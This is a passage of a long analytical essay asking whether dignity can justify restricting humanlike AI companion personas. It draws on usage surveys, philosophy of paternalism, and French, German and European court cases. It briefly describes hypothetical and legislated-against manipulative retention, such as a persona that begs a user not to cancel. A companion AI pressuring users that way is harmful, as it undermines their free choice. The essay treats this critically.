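# Can Dignity Justify Restricting Humanlike AI Personas That Users Want?

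## What are humanlike AI personas, and what would it mean to restrict them for the sake of dignity?

A humanlike AI persona is a character that a company or a user gives to an AI system. It has a name, a voice or writing style, a personality, and often a life history and professed feelings. The system usually runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. The same model can answer tax questions in one chat and play a retired sailor in another. An AI companion is a service that people build or use for an ongoing emotional relationship, such as friendship or romance.

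Some philosophers, treaty drafters and regulators hold that humanlike AI personas offend human dignity, and some governments have begun to restrict them. Many of the people who would lose something are adults who know they are talking to software. Whether dignity can justify overruling them depends on what a government would take away and on which of two senses of "dignity" is meant.

### What makes a persona humanlike

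Replika, a companion app that launched in 2017, combines most of the features that make an AI persona humanlike. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, describe how its users pick a name and an avatar, specify whether the character is a friend or a romantic partner, and talk to it in voice calls. The app also stores earlier conversations, so the character can ask on Thursday about Tuesday's job interview. A chatbot without this memory can still be charming, but it can't build on what the user told it before.

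Designers add many of these cues on purpose. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) count names, human voices and visible bodies among the deliberate ones, along with smaller touches such as emojis and the "typing" icon. Other cues are unplanned. A language model learns by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, and that text is full of first-hand accounts of human states and experiences, so a model can claim a childhood or a fear of being alone that no designer asked for. A company could easily comply with a rule against typing icons, but a rule against ever professing a feeling would require further training or filtering, and some such claims would probably still occur.

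A system's humanlike design is easily confused with how users perceive it. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses "humanlikeness" for design choices that imitate human traits and "anthropomorphism" for people's tendency to attribute human traits to a thing. Either can occur without the other. People see a sad face in a car's headlights even though nobody designed them to look sad, and a particular user may not attribute human traits to a chatbot with a name and a warm voice. Legislators can regulate a system's design, but this may not change how users perceive it.

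Knowing that a system is a machine doesn't stop people from perceiving it as humanlike. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments from 1994 in which Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber found that people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew these were machines. Loneliness seems to strengthen the tendency. In another experiment they cite, researchers made people more aware of their own loneliness, and those people saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human.

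Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 users of Replika and 101 users of ChatGPT, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot, and held 30 interviews. Interviewees described deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience, a combination the researchers call "bounded personhood". It sounds contradictory but apparently isn't rare among heavy users. The study shows that a user can be attached to a chatbot without being confused about what it is, but it is a poor guide to how common such attachments are, because the researchers recruited partly through social media groups for fans of each product.

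### Who uses companions, and for what

Estimates of the share of adults who use AI this way range from 4% to about a third, mostly because surveys word the question differently.

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) defines "AI companion users" broadly and puts them at 27% of American adults who use the internet. YouGov surveyed 4,031 adults in May 2026, of whom 1,000 qualified. To qualify, a person had to use a language model at least occasionally and to have used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Within this group, 66% had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. These figures imply that about 5% of adult internet users had used a chatbot when lonely and a little over 2% for romantic chat.

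That loneliness figure is close to the narrower measure from Pew Research Center. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew in February and found that about half use chatbots (*Americans and AI 2026*). Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a chart from the same survey, puts use for emotional support or advice at 10% and use for companionship at 4%.

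Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) is an outlier. In that poll of 1,000 US adults, 35% had tried a companion app at least once and 8% called themselves frequent users. The 35% figure is hard to believe if only half of adults use any chatbot. Some respondents probably counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

British figures show the same gap between occasional and regular use. In a survey of 2,028 people for the UK government AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), 31% of regular users of language models use them for personal and emotional support and a quarter for meaningful conversation, while only a small minority talk to characters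 on companion apps.

The typical American companion user, by Elon's broad definition, is under 50. Among internet users, 36% of those aged 18 to 29 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 qualify, compared with 14% of those over 65. Men are somewhat more likely to qualify than women (30% compared with 24%). Most companion users don't build elaborate characters. Only 19% have named their chatbot and 16% have customised its personality, though 31% consider it a friend. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. A strict rule would therefore be a small loss for most of these users but a large one for a minority.

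Most of them also don't use companion apps. In the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around fictional characters. Manoli and colleagues found people confiding in ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents mainly as a tool for tasks, and other people using Replika, a companion app, as a writing assistant. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back. A rule that covers only products marketed as companions will therefore miss most of the relationships it is meant to address, while a rule that covers humanlike features will also apply to the assistants people use for homework and taxes.

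### Five kinds of restriction

"Restricting personas" can mean anything from adding a line of text to deleting a character that someone has talked to every night for two years. From mildest to strictest, the main options are these:

1. Telling users that the persona is an AI. The operator gives notice when a conversation starts. According to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Washington goes furthest among the US states: providers there must also prevent a chatbot from expressly representing itself as human to any user, adult or child.
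2. Repeated reminders. In Washington, as the National Law Review reports, the notice has to come back every three hours during continued use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes an hourly version for users whom the operator knows to be minors.
3. Bans on manipulative retention, which is design that keeps users engaged through guilt, feigned distress or similar pressure. State lawmakers have mostly written such limits for minors, and their examples include prompting a child to come back for more support and praising the child excessively. A ban for adults might cover a companion that pleads whenever its user tries to say goodnight.
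4. Bans on professed feelings. The persona keeps its name, voice and memory, but the operator must stop it from telling users that it loves, misses or needs them. The think tank behind Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists the prevention of "emotional/anthropomorphic deception" among the safeguards in state chatbot legislation, and a strict reading of that phrase would come close to such a ban.
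5. Removal of companion personas altogether, as ByteDance and Alibaba did with user-made characters shortly before new Chinese rules took effect in July 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*.

The order follows how much of the persona each restriction leaves intact, which is only a rough guide to how much a user will mind. Someone who has always known that her companion is software may find a reminder every three hours more insulting than a ban on guilt trips, because the ban takes away nothing she asked for. The fourth step, a ban on professed feelings, is a sharper change because it removes part of what the user came for. An operator can comply with the first three and still deliver the relationship she wants, with some interruptions.

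### Two ideas of dignity

Part of the difficulty in this debate is that nearly everyone supports human dignity. In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw*, Beyleveld and Brownsword (2001) found two opposed conceptions of dignity in arguments about cloning, euthanasia and the sale of body parts. The same contrast applies fairly easily to chatbots.

They call the first conception "human dignity as empowerment". On this view, human beings have intrinsic dignity, which is the basis of human rights and chiefly demands respect for each person's autonomy. This report uses the plainer name "dignity as autonomy", meaning a person's claim to have their choices about their life respected. Because the claim belongs to the person, they can decide whether to press it. A patient who lets a medical student watch an intimate examination has lost no dignity in this sense, because she agreed.

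The second conception, "human dignity as constraint", covers several views that begin from duties instead of rights. Some of these duties are to other people, and others are to oneself, such as the duty of self-respect. The version that matters most for personas is objective dignity, a value that binds everyone and that the person concerned cannot waive. On this view, a person's consent to a degrading act doesn't make the act less degrading.

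Beyleveld and Brownsword lean towards empowerment, though they rest dignity on "vulnerable agency" rather than on autonomy as such. A person who can choose can still be worn down, deceived or exploited, and someone who cares about her autonomy has reason to object to all three. Treating dignity as autonomy therefore does not entitle companies to do whatever users click "accept" on.

Restricting what a willing adult can use can also be criticized as paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that one party acts paternalistically when it interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or otherwise serve that person's interests, values or good. A persona law can still be paternalistic toward users even though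 it binds the company rather than the user. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which interferes with the manufacturer in order to protect smokers from a harm they have accepted.

Soft paternalism means interfering with a choice for the chooser's own good because the choice is uninformed, manipulated or otherwise not fully voluntary, while hard paternalism means interfering for the same reason with a choice that is fully voluntary. Dworkin illustrates the difference with an example from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal philosopher, in which a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge and doesn't speak the language of the people shouting at him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist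 thinks it may sometimes be right to keep holding him back even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the soft position as the general rule that paternalism can be justifiable only when the person did not choose the action in a "substantially voluntary" way. Telling people that a persona is an AI fits comfortably within soft paternalism, but taking the persona away from someone who already knows does not.

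A third possibility, which critics of dignity laws tend to overlook, is that a state may forbid something because it is wrong or degrading in itself, whether or not it harms the person who agreed to it. Philosophers call this legal moralism. Dworkin's example is dwarf tossing, a barroom contest in which customers compete to throw a person with dwarfism the farthest. The person is paid and wears protective gear. Someone might want to ban the contest without believing that it injures the person. Appeals to objective dignity often take this form, and in those cases it is no answer to say that the state shouldn't protect people from their own choices. If the defender of the ban adds that degrading yourself makes your own life worse, the argument turns back into paternalism, this time about a person's moral welfare. Dworkin admits that legal moralism and this kind of paternalism are hard to tell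 apart.

The two ideas of dignity can lead to very different conclusions about the same person, as an invented example shows. Denise is 54, divorced, and works nights as an ambulance dispatcher. For two years she has talked most mornings to Martin, a persona on a companion app. Martin has a Norfolk accent and a backstory about growing up on a pig farm. He remembers her colleagues' names and tells her that he loves her. Denise knows that the farm is fictional and that, as far as anyone can tell, Martin does not love her. She sees her sister on Sundays, can easily afford the subscription, and has thought about whether she would rather be dating and decided that she would not. The government now proposes to ban personas from professing feelings.

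For someone who understands dignity as autonomy, the ban itself insults Denise's dignity. She is a competent adult who has decided how to arrange her private life, nobody has fooled her, and officials want to restrict what she may hear at home because they find it sad. Someone who holds that dignity is objective can accept all of this and still support the ban. On that view, selling declarations of love from a thing that loves nobody may degrade the person who receives them, and Denise's agreement cannot settle the matter because she cannot waive the value at stake. The defender of the ban must still show that Martin degrades someone, since setting consent aside doesn't by itself establish that.

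A soft paternalist would check that Denise knows what Martin is and that nobody is manipulating her, and would then leave her alone. A hard paternalist would ask whether Martin is good for her. Evidence about loneliness or dependence could change the hard paternalist's mind in either direction, but it would not affect the objection from objective dignity, which would apply even if Denise were thriving.

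Suppose, though, that the company changes the app so that Martin weeps and begs Denise not to let him die whenever she tries to cancel. She may know that nobody is dying and give in anyway. A defender of her autonomy now also has a reason to restrict the persona, because the company is interfering with her ability to choose. People who hold either idea of dignity can support banning the begging while still disagreeing about the declarations of love.

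## When have courts let dignity override a person's consent, and when have they refused?

European courts have decided several times whether a state may protect adults' dignity against their own wishes. They accepted dignity as a justification for restrictions in cases about dwarf tossing, peep shows and a laser game, but rejected it in cases about prostitution, face veils and assisted suicide. None of these cases involved AI, but lawyers on both sides of a dispute over chatbot personas would probably start with them because they show what judges have required before overriding an adult's consent.

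### Dwarf tossing and public order

Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began working in July 1991 for a company that staged "dwarf tossing" in discotheques. He wore padding modelled on an American football uniform, and customers threw him onto an air bed. According to Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, the customers were more or less drunk and picked him up by a handle like a suitcase, and the French record for a throw was 3.30 metres. Wackenheim had been lonely and unemployed before he took the job, which paid 20,000 francs a month, and he wanted to keep it.

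The mayors of Morsang-sur-Orge, near Paris, and Aix-en-Provence banned shows planned in their towns. Wackenheim and the company challenged both bans and won both cases in 1992. The administrative court in Marseille found no offence to dignity. The Versailles court held that even if the show was degrading, a mayor could not ban it without a particular local reason.

The Versailles court followed the usual understanding of "public order", the legal ground on which French mayors may ban events. The municipal code listed "good order, safety, security and public health", and lawyers had traditionally taken this to cover threats such as riots, noise and disease. The jurist Maurice Hauriou wrote in 1927 that the police deal with "material and external" order and do not pursue moral order in people's ideas. Under a 1933 precedent, a mayor who feared disorder could ban an event only if the police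 would be unable to control the disorder. Nobody expected a riot in Morsang-sur-Orge, and Wackenheim wore padding, so the towns could win only if public order included dignity.

Patrick Frydman, the "government commissioner" in the case (an independent adviser to the judges, despite the title), argued that public order included respect for dignity. He pointed out that mayors had long had the power to act against indecency, and that since 1959 they had been able to ban a film for its immorality if local circumstances supported the ban. In his view, public morality was therefore already part of public order, and respect for dignity was an essential part of public morality. There was also no national authority supervising live shows and no criminal law covering dwarf tossing, so nobody could stop it if mayors lacked the power.

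Frydman rejected the objection that Wackenheim had agreed. He argued that dignity is an absolute concept and can't depend on each person's opinion of it. A victim's submission to violence doesn't make the violence lawful, he said, and the state already protects people from themselves by requiring seat belts. He thought payment made things worse, because dignity should be outside commerce. He also said it would be shocking to put one man's advantage above the humiliation of an entire community.

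The seat belt comparison shows that a state may sometimes protect a person's body against that person's will, but driving without a seat belt isn't usually considered undignified. The argument about the community is stronger because it concerns people who never consented. France's association for people of short stature had publicly condemned the shows. If customers learn to see people with dwarfism as things to throw, Wackenheim can't consent to that on behalf of the others.

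In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, restored the Morsang ban, and it restored the Aix ban the same day. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor may ban a show that undermines dignity even without special local circumstances. Dwarf tossing did so "by its very object" because it used a disabled person, presented as such, as a projectile. It made no difference that Wackenheim wore padding, took part willingly and was paid. His freedom to work did not prevent a ban either, because only a ban would end the disturbance to public order. The court's reasoning is only a few paragraphs long and does not define dignity.

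Wackenheim then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, arguing among other things that dignity consists in having a job. The committee's decision, *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), is narrower than an international endorsement, though defenders of dignity laws often cite it as one. The committee refused to consider whether the ban had violated his private life, because he had never raised that complaint in the French courts. The European Commission of Human Rights had turned him away in 1996 partly for the same reason.

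The committee decided only the discrimination claim. Wackenheim objected that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism. The committee answered that they were the only people customers could throw, which gave France an objective reason for the distinction. It also said that France had shown the ban to be necessary for public order, and that the considerations of dignity involved were compatible with the Covenant. This supports dignity as a ground for restriction, but neither body weighed the ban against his right to a private life.

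French judges have since used the principle with some restraint. In 1990 the mayor of Arcueil, another town near Paris, banned posters for *messageries roses*, sex-chat services that people reached through Minitel terminals before the web. In *Commune d'Arcueil* (1997), the Conseil d'État ruled against the town, holding that the services' immorality, even if proven, could not justify the ban without particular local circumstances. The town also invoked dignity but offered nothing to support the claim. A French mayor who invokes dignity therefore need not prove local circumstances, but still has to show that something is degrading. Paid erotic conversation by text is about as close as French case law of the 1990s comes to an AI companion, although the ban covered only the advertising.

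Frydman had foreseen this limit. He thought that erotic and pornographic shows, however crude, generally did not attack dignity, and he conceded that ideas of what is degrading change. In 1924 the Conseil d'État had let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene". Frydman suggested that the French of a century before him were more shocked by erotic shows than by the display of people with deformities, while his own contemporaries felt the reverse.

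The best-known later use of the principle did not override anyone's consent to their own treatment. In January 2014 the Conseil d'État stopped a show by the comedian Dieudonné M'bala M'bala, whose earlier performances had included antisemitic remarks. Les Carrés Rouge's *L'essentiel du droit administratif général*, a student textbook, calls the order controversial and traces it to the dwarf-tossing ruling. The Conseil d'État's *L'ordre public* likewise lists dignity among the values that public order now covers, and mentions defending the Holocaust as an attack on that order. In these cases the state protects the targets of the speech, who have not consented to it. Thirty years after the 1995 ruling, the town that won the case was a host of a conference about it, and Morsang-sur-Orge's *Programme des Entretiens de Morsang sur Orge* (2025) presents the decision as a continuing source of debate.

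### Peep shows and a laser game in Germany

Article 1 of Germany's constitution declares dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. The duty to protect can require officials to act against private businesses. Judges usually apply the "object formula" of the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig, under which a person's dignity is violated when someone degrades that particular person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity (Hoven and Rotter, 2010, *Ultimate Fighting*).

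In 1981 the Federal Administrative Court applied this idea to a man who wanted a licence for a peep show. *Peepshow (Sachverhalt)* (Grupp, Stelkens and Hellmich, 2013), an invented case for Berlin law students, describes the usual arrangement. A naked woman turns on a revolving stage inside a ring of one-person booths. A coin raises a shutter for a fixed time, and one-way glass stops her from seeing who is watching. The officials in the invented case object that customers buy her like goods from a vending machine, and that the closed booths let customers masturbate.

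Völzmann (2014), in *Geschlechtsdiskriminierende Wirtschaftswerbung*, a study of sexist advertising, quotes the 1981 ruling on peep shows. The judges held that a peep show gives the woman "a degrading, object-like role" and offers her as a mere stimulus for sexual interests. Her consent could not change this, they reasoned, because dignity is an objective value that no individual can effectively waive. The state had to defend her dignity even if she had a different idea of what it required. The ruling was narrow, however, because the judges did not consider striptease degrading in this way.

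The Federal Administrative Court also ruled against live sex shows, as Hoven and Rotter report, and a court in Munich extended the reasoning to topless mud wrestling and the display of women in a cage. A court in Neustadt relied on the same reasoning to rule against a German version of dwarf tossing, in a decision published in 1993. According to Völzmann, the judges found that the event appealed to people because they could show off their physical superiority over another person to applause. The judges added that such events risked lowering people's inhibitions in dealing with others.

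Nobody has formally overruled the peep-show decision, but its standing is uncertain. A higher court in Hamburg departed from it in the 1980s, while the Federal Administrative Court held to its position in later rulings. The federal parliament then passed a law, in force from 2002, that recognised prostitution contracts. Völzmann (2014) found no later ruling by the Federal Administrative Court on dignity and commercial sex. She infers that the court still considers consent irrelevant in some cases, because it took that view of soldiers humiliated by their superiors. That comparison is weak, because a subordinate's consent to humiliation is already doubtful. *Peepshow (Lösungsvorschlag)* (Grupp, Stelkens and Hellmich, 2026), the updated model answer to the student case, favours treating running a peep show as a constitutionally protected occupation, partly on the ground that parliament, not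 the courts, should decide which occupations are harmful enough to ban.

The laser game is more useful for thinking about personas because it had no obvious victim. In 1994 a company called Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players carried laser devices shaped like sub-machine guns. Omega had told the authorities that players would only hit sensors fixed along the corridors, but officials noticed that players also wore sensors on their jackets. The officials prohibited games in which people fired on human targets and so "played at killing", with a fine of 10,000 marks for every game, but did not prohibit shooting at the sensors on the walls.

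Omega lost in the German courts. The 2004 European judgment, reprinted in Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law*, sets out the Federal Administrative Court's reasoning. The German judges said a game can violate dignity by degrading an opponent, which they did not find here. It can also do so by awakening or strengthening in the player an attitude that denies each person's right to respect, and acting out violence for fun could have that effect. They considered dignity too basic for anyone to waive for entertainment. On this theory, a game can violate dignity even if all the players enjoy it and treat each other well.

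The case reached the European Court of Justice because Omega used equipment and a game format from a British firm, Pulsar, which sold them legally in Britain. A German ban therefore restricted trade in services between member states. EU law permits such restrictions on grounds of "public policy", a concept close to public order, but only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The court accepted dignity as such an interest. Respect for dignity is a general principle of EU law as well as German law, and member states may protect it even when doing so restricts free trade.

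The court did not require other member states to share Germany's view of what dignity forbids. Omega might have won if it had. An earlier judgment on lotteries had mentioned moral concerns that all member states shared, but the court explained that it had not meant this as a general condition. What threatens public policy can differ between countries and periods, so a German ban was not disproportionate merely because Britain allowed the game. The court also noted that Bonn had prohibited only the variant with human targets and had therefore gone no further than necessary.

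The judgment gives a state room to restrict an activity to protect dignity, but the European judges relied on the German courts' finding that laser games are degrading rather than making their own. They asked whether EU law prevented the restriction. The challenge also rested on a company's freedom to trade, and no player argued that adults should be free to pretend to shoot their friends.

German courts have been less consistent than the judgment suggests. Hoven and Rotter list several that disagreed about laser games, and report that by 2010 no court had banned paintball on dignity grounds. It is hard to see why laser games should harm human dignity more than paintball, in which players shoot at each other for the same purpose. A Dresden court held in 2003 that nobody had shown a social consensus against such games, and compared them with fencing, boxing and karate.

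### Courts that sided with the willing adult

The owner of Café Pssst in Berlin ran a bar where customers could meet prostitutes and take them to rooms she rented out at the back. The women decided whether, when and how to work. Officials knew this and suggested that she put a front man in charge of the brothel, so that on paper it would be a separate business. She refused. The authorities then withdrew her bar licence under a law against licensees who promote "immorality".

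She sued, and Berlin's administrative court found in her favour in 2000. The case note *Sittenwidrigkeit der nackten Bürgerin* sets out two lines of reasoning. The first concerns public order, which in German law covers the unwritten rules that people generally consider necessary for living together. The court held that officials may act only against conduct that is visible to outsiders and can affect the public. A detective testified that nothing unusual happened in the bar, where the women wore ordinary clothes and did not approach customers, so the court found that what adults lawfully did in the back rooms could not disturb public order.

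The judges' second line of reasoning, about dignity, was that the authorities could not use Article 1 against women who had made their own decisions, and that closing the bar would only have worsened their situation. They wrote that anyone who thinks prostitutes' dignity needs protecting against their will is attacking the freedom that dignity protects. This reasoning treats dignity as autonomy, which is almost the opposite of the 1981 reasoning.

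The judges also tried to find out what German society thought. They wrote to 50 academics, associations, trade unions and church bodies. Only 17 gave a substantive answer; 11 replied that they could not speak for their members, and 22 did not reply. This was a weak survey, but the judges also relied on press coverage, opinion polls, official practice and pending legislation. That was more evidence than the Federal Administrative Court had offered in its earlier rulings, which the Berlin judges thought had merely repeated one another. A first-instance court can't overrule a federal one, but the law on prostitution soon moved in the same direction.

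The European Court of Human Rights considered this question in 2014, in *S.A.S. v. France*. A French law banned face coverings in public, with fines of up to 150 euros. The applicant, a Muslim woman, sometimes wore a full-face veil and said that no one in her family, including her husband, pressured her to. The French government defended the law partly by arguing that the veil offends human dignity.

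The court rejected that defence. It reasoned that many people might find the veil strange, but that it expressed a cultural identity, and there was no evidence that women who wore it meant to show contempt for the people they met. Respect for dignity therefore could not justify a blanket ban. The court also rejected the argument from sexual equality, because a state can't invoke equality to forbid a practice that the women concerned defend as their own free choice.

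The applicant still lost, because the court upheld the law by 15 votes to 2 on the ground of "living together", the idea that social life in public places depends on open faces and that other people may expect to see them. The two dissenting judges found this far too vague. In 2018 the UN committee that had heard Wackenheim's complaint agreed with them and found that the French ban violated religious freedom. In Strasbourg, at least, a government whose dignity argument fails can still win its case with an argument about society.

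The German Constitutional Court went furthest in February 2020, when it struck down a 2015 law that made it a crime to offer help with suicide as a regular service, whether or not for profit. Seriously ill people who wanted such help had challenged the law, as had associations and doctors who provided it. The court held that the right to shape one's own life, which it derives from dignity and personal freedom, includes a right to end that life and to accept help from people willing to give it. The right does not depend on being ill, and the state may not judge a person's reasons by its own standards of what is sensible.

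Supporters of the law had argued that a person who kills herself destroys the basis of her own dignity. The court answered that a freely chosen death can be a final expression of the autonomy that dignity protects. It also held that parliament may not use the criminal law just to preserve a moral consensus. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 1981 ruling, in which the state defended the value of dignity against the woman's own view of it. The cases do differ, because refusing a licence is milder than a criminal penalty and a peep show matters less to most people than how they die. But the Constitutional Court has the final word on what the German constitution means, and it now connects dignity closely with self-determination.

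The judgment leaves the state considerable room to regulate assisted suicide. The court took seriously the danger that suicide services might become normal and put pressure on old or sick people, and it accepted that the state may make sure a decision is informed, lasting and free from pressure or acute mental illness. It mentioned compulsory counselling, waiting periods, checks on providers and bans on especially dangerous forms of assistance. But parliament could not leave people who had freely decided with no realistic way to act on that decision.

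### What separates the rulings

The table compares the cases on five points.

| Case and outcome | Who was supposedly degraded | Who consented | Public? | Sold? | Was there a milder limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarf tossing, ban upheld | The performer, and people with dwarfism generally | The performer | Yes, in discotheques | Yes | No, according to the court |
| Peep show, licence refused | The woman on stage | The woman | Partly: a venue open to customers, with closed booths | Yes | The court did not object to striptease |
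| Laser game, ban upheld | No particular player; respect for people in general | All players | Yes, in a commercial venue | Yes | Yes: officials banned only human targets |
| Café Pssst, licence restored | The prostitutes | The prostitutes | No, the rooms were out of sight | Yes | Yes: ordinary rules on noise, minors and crime |
| Face veil, dignity rejected but ban upheld | The wearer, or those who met her | The wearer | Yes | No | The court rejected dignity without needing one |
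| Assisted suicide, ban struck down | The person who dies | The person who dies | No | Sometimes | Yes: counselling, waiting periods, checks on providers |

A sale combined with a public setting explains the different outcomes better than either feature alone. Whenever dignity overrode consent, someone was selling the activity to customers in a venue open to the public, and each case where courts refused lacked at least one of those features. Consent can't explain the difference, because every row involves a willing adult. Neither can sale alone, since the prostitutes at Café Pssst charged for their services, or a public setting alone, since veils are worn in the street. The Arcueil posters are an extra case that fits less well, because they were both public and commercial, but the town had not even tried to show that anyone's dignity was at risk.

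A possible rival explanation is that European judges have become more respectful of adults' choices over time. Every measure that courts upheld on dignity grounds dates from before 1995, while the refusals came in 2000, 2014 and 2020. Six cases from different legal systems can't settle which explanation is right, especially since they are famous partly because they were unusual.

In the dwarf-tossing, peep-show and laser cases, judges mainly weighed dignity against the freedom to work or do business. In the veil and suicide cases, they weighed it against a person's private life, beliefs or control over her own existence, which courts protect much more strongly. A company that challenged a persona ban as a restriction on trade might therefore do worse than a user who challenged it as an intrusion into her private life.

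### A private chat with a persona

Denise, the invented ambulance dispatcher who talks to a persona called Martin most mornings, would have a strong case on most of these points.

The object formula condemns treating a person as a thing, which Denise isn't doing when she treats software somewhat like a person. Martin can't be a victim in the way Wackenheim was unless software like him has a dignity of its own, which none of these courts had any reason to consider. A persona that copied a real person without permission would be a different case, because someone outside the conversation could complain.

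The remaining theory, the one behind the laser ban, does not require a victim. A state could argue that some personas strengthen an attitude that denies other people's right to respect. This is plausible for a character designed solely to let users act out rape or torture, and a German court that accepted the reasoning about simulated killing might well accept it there. The argument is harder to apply to Denise's chats with Martin about her colleagues and his imaginary pigs. An official would have to explain how simulated affection encourages contempt for people, and the paintball rulings suggest that at least some German judges would ask for evidence.

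In the dwarf-tossing and peep-show cases, the consenting person was the performer, and the courts worried about what customers were doing to him or her. With an AI persona, the only person who could be degraded is the customer. Frydman raised a similar idea when he asked whether dwarf tossing offended the spectators' dignity as much as that of the people they threw, but he left the question open and the Conseil d'État did not address it.

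Of the six cases, only the laser game and assisted suicide involved a ban on a provider whose willing customers were the people at issue, and the courts reached opposite results. Denise's case resembles the laser game because she uses a commercial product with no physical danger or medical purpose. It resembles the suicide case because she is making a personal decision about how to arrange her own life. The second resemblance seems more important, because a player who may no longer shoot at jackets can still shoot at the wall, while Denise would lose part of a relationship she has kept up for two years.

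**Is it public?** Denise talks to Martin at home, where nobody watches. When Wackenheim invoked his right to privacy, the French government replied that it could hardly protect him, because letting people throw you in a discotheque for money is a public occupation. That argument would not apply to Denise. The Berlin court's reasoning would also help her, because nothing she does is visible to the outside world. Public order is a weak legal basis for interfering with her conversations, although officials could more easily use it against a lurid advertisement for the app at a bus stop.

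Private chats could still be regulated. The limits of public order bind mayors, police and licensing officials, but a parliament can pass a statute about private conduct, as Germany's did with assisted suicide, provided the statute respects constitutional and human rights. A persona ban would be hard to defend as a way of "living together" in the French sense, however, because that argument depended on people meeting face to face in shared places.

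Denise pays for a subscription, so her case has the commercial element that troubled Frydman. In his view, a company that charges for declarations of love behaves worse than one that gives them away. But Café Pssst also charged, and the Berlin judges did not think that payment made a free choice degrading. Some users also pay no one, such as a person who runs a freely available model on her own computer with a character she wrote herself.

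**Is there a milder limit?** Bonn's ban in the laser case was careful because it removed the human targets and left the rest of the game alone. Shutting down companion apps altogether would be like closing the laserdrome. A government could instead forbid only the feature it considers degrading, such as begging a user not to leave or, more controversially, professing love. Gentler options include clear notices and checks on providers, which are roughly equivalent to the Constitutional Court's examples of counselling and waiting periods.

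How much a milder limit helps depends on what officials say is wrong. If the problem is that Denise is being deceived or pressured, a notice or a ban on begging may fix it and let her keep Martin. If a machine's professions of love are degrading in themselves, a notice cannot fix that, just as Wackenheim's padding could not save the dwarf-tossing shows. The Conseil d'État found an outright ban necessary because it had decided that the activity was degrading "by its very object". A government that wants to ban Martin's declarations of love would have to establish that they are degrading in the same way, even though no person is being thrown.

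## Does treating a chatbot as a person offend the user's own dignity?

The judges who upheld the ban on dwarf tossing could point to a man being thrown. Anyone who wants to restrict Martin, the persona Denise talks to most mornings, has to explain how a private conversation can degrade the only person taking part in it. The philosophers van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen give the most developed explanation in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025), where they argue that people who treat chatbots like fellow persons fail to respect themselves. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* (2026), they call these failures "subtle but significant".

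### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with a distinction that the American philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977 between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is the admiration people earn by doing something well, such as playing tennis. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to what someone is, and a person deserves it however badly she plays. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that people who ask "have you no self-respect?" are talking about recognition, meaning whether someone takes her own status as a person seriously. Denise's admiration for Martin's jokes is appraisal respect, so it doesn't put her dignity at risk.

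In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall ties dignity to the demands people make on each other. If a stranger is standing on your foot, you will probably tell him to get off rather than explain that pain is bad and that moving would reduce it. In telling him to get off, you claim a say over what happens to your foot and assume that he can understand the claim and hold himself to it. You wouldn't make that demand of a fallen branch, because it can do neither. For Darwall, a person's dignity includes this authority to make demands, and everyone who can make and answer them has it equally.

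Van der Rijt and colleagues combine this view with a claim about software. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person's dignity is her standing as a moral agent among others, with the authority to make claims on them and hold them to account.
2. People respect that authority by recognising it in each other, so this kind of respect is reciprocal.
3. Current chatbots imitate human conversation but lack the moral and rational capacities that such recognition requires.
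4. Users nevertheless often behave towards chatbots in ways that convey this respect, partly because companies seem to design chatbots to draw it out.
5. A user who does this grants a standing to something that cannot grant it back, and so falls short of the respect she has a duty to show for her own dignity.

The last step is the contentious one. A critic could accept every earlier step and conclude only that the user has made a mistake, like a man who waves at a mannequin. The man has taken it for a person, but it would be odd to say he has lowered himself.

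Van der Rijt and colleagues nevertheless regard such behaviour as a violation of self-respect, and the story of Caligula's horse helps to explain why someone might agree. According to Roman gossip, the emperor planned to make his horse Incitatus a consul, one of the two highest officials in the state. A senator who stood up when Incitatus entered would have honoured an animal that could not notice the courtesy, return it or benefit from it. This seems worse than a mistake, because the senator would have treated his own standing as something he could share with a horse.

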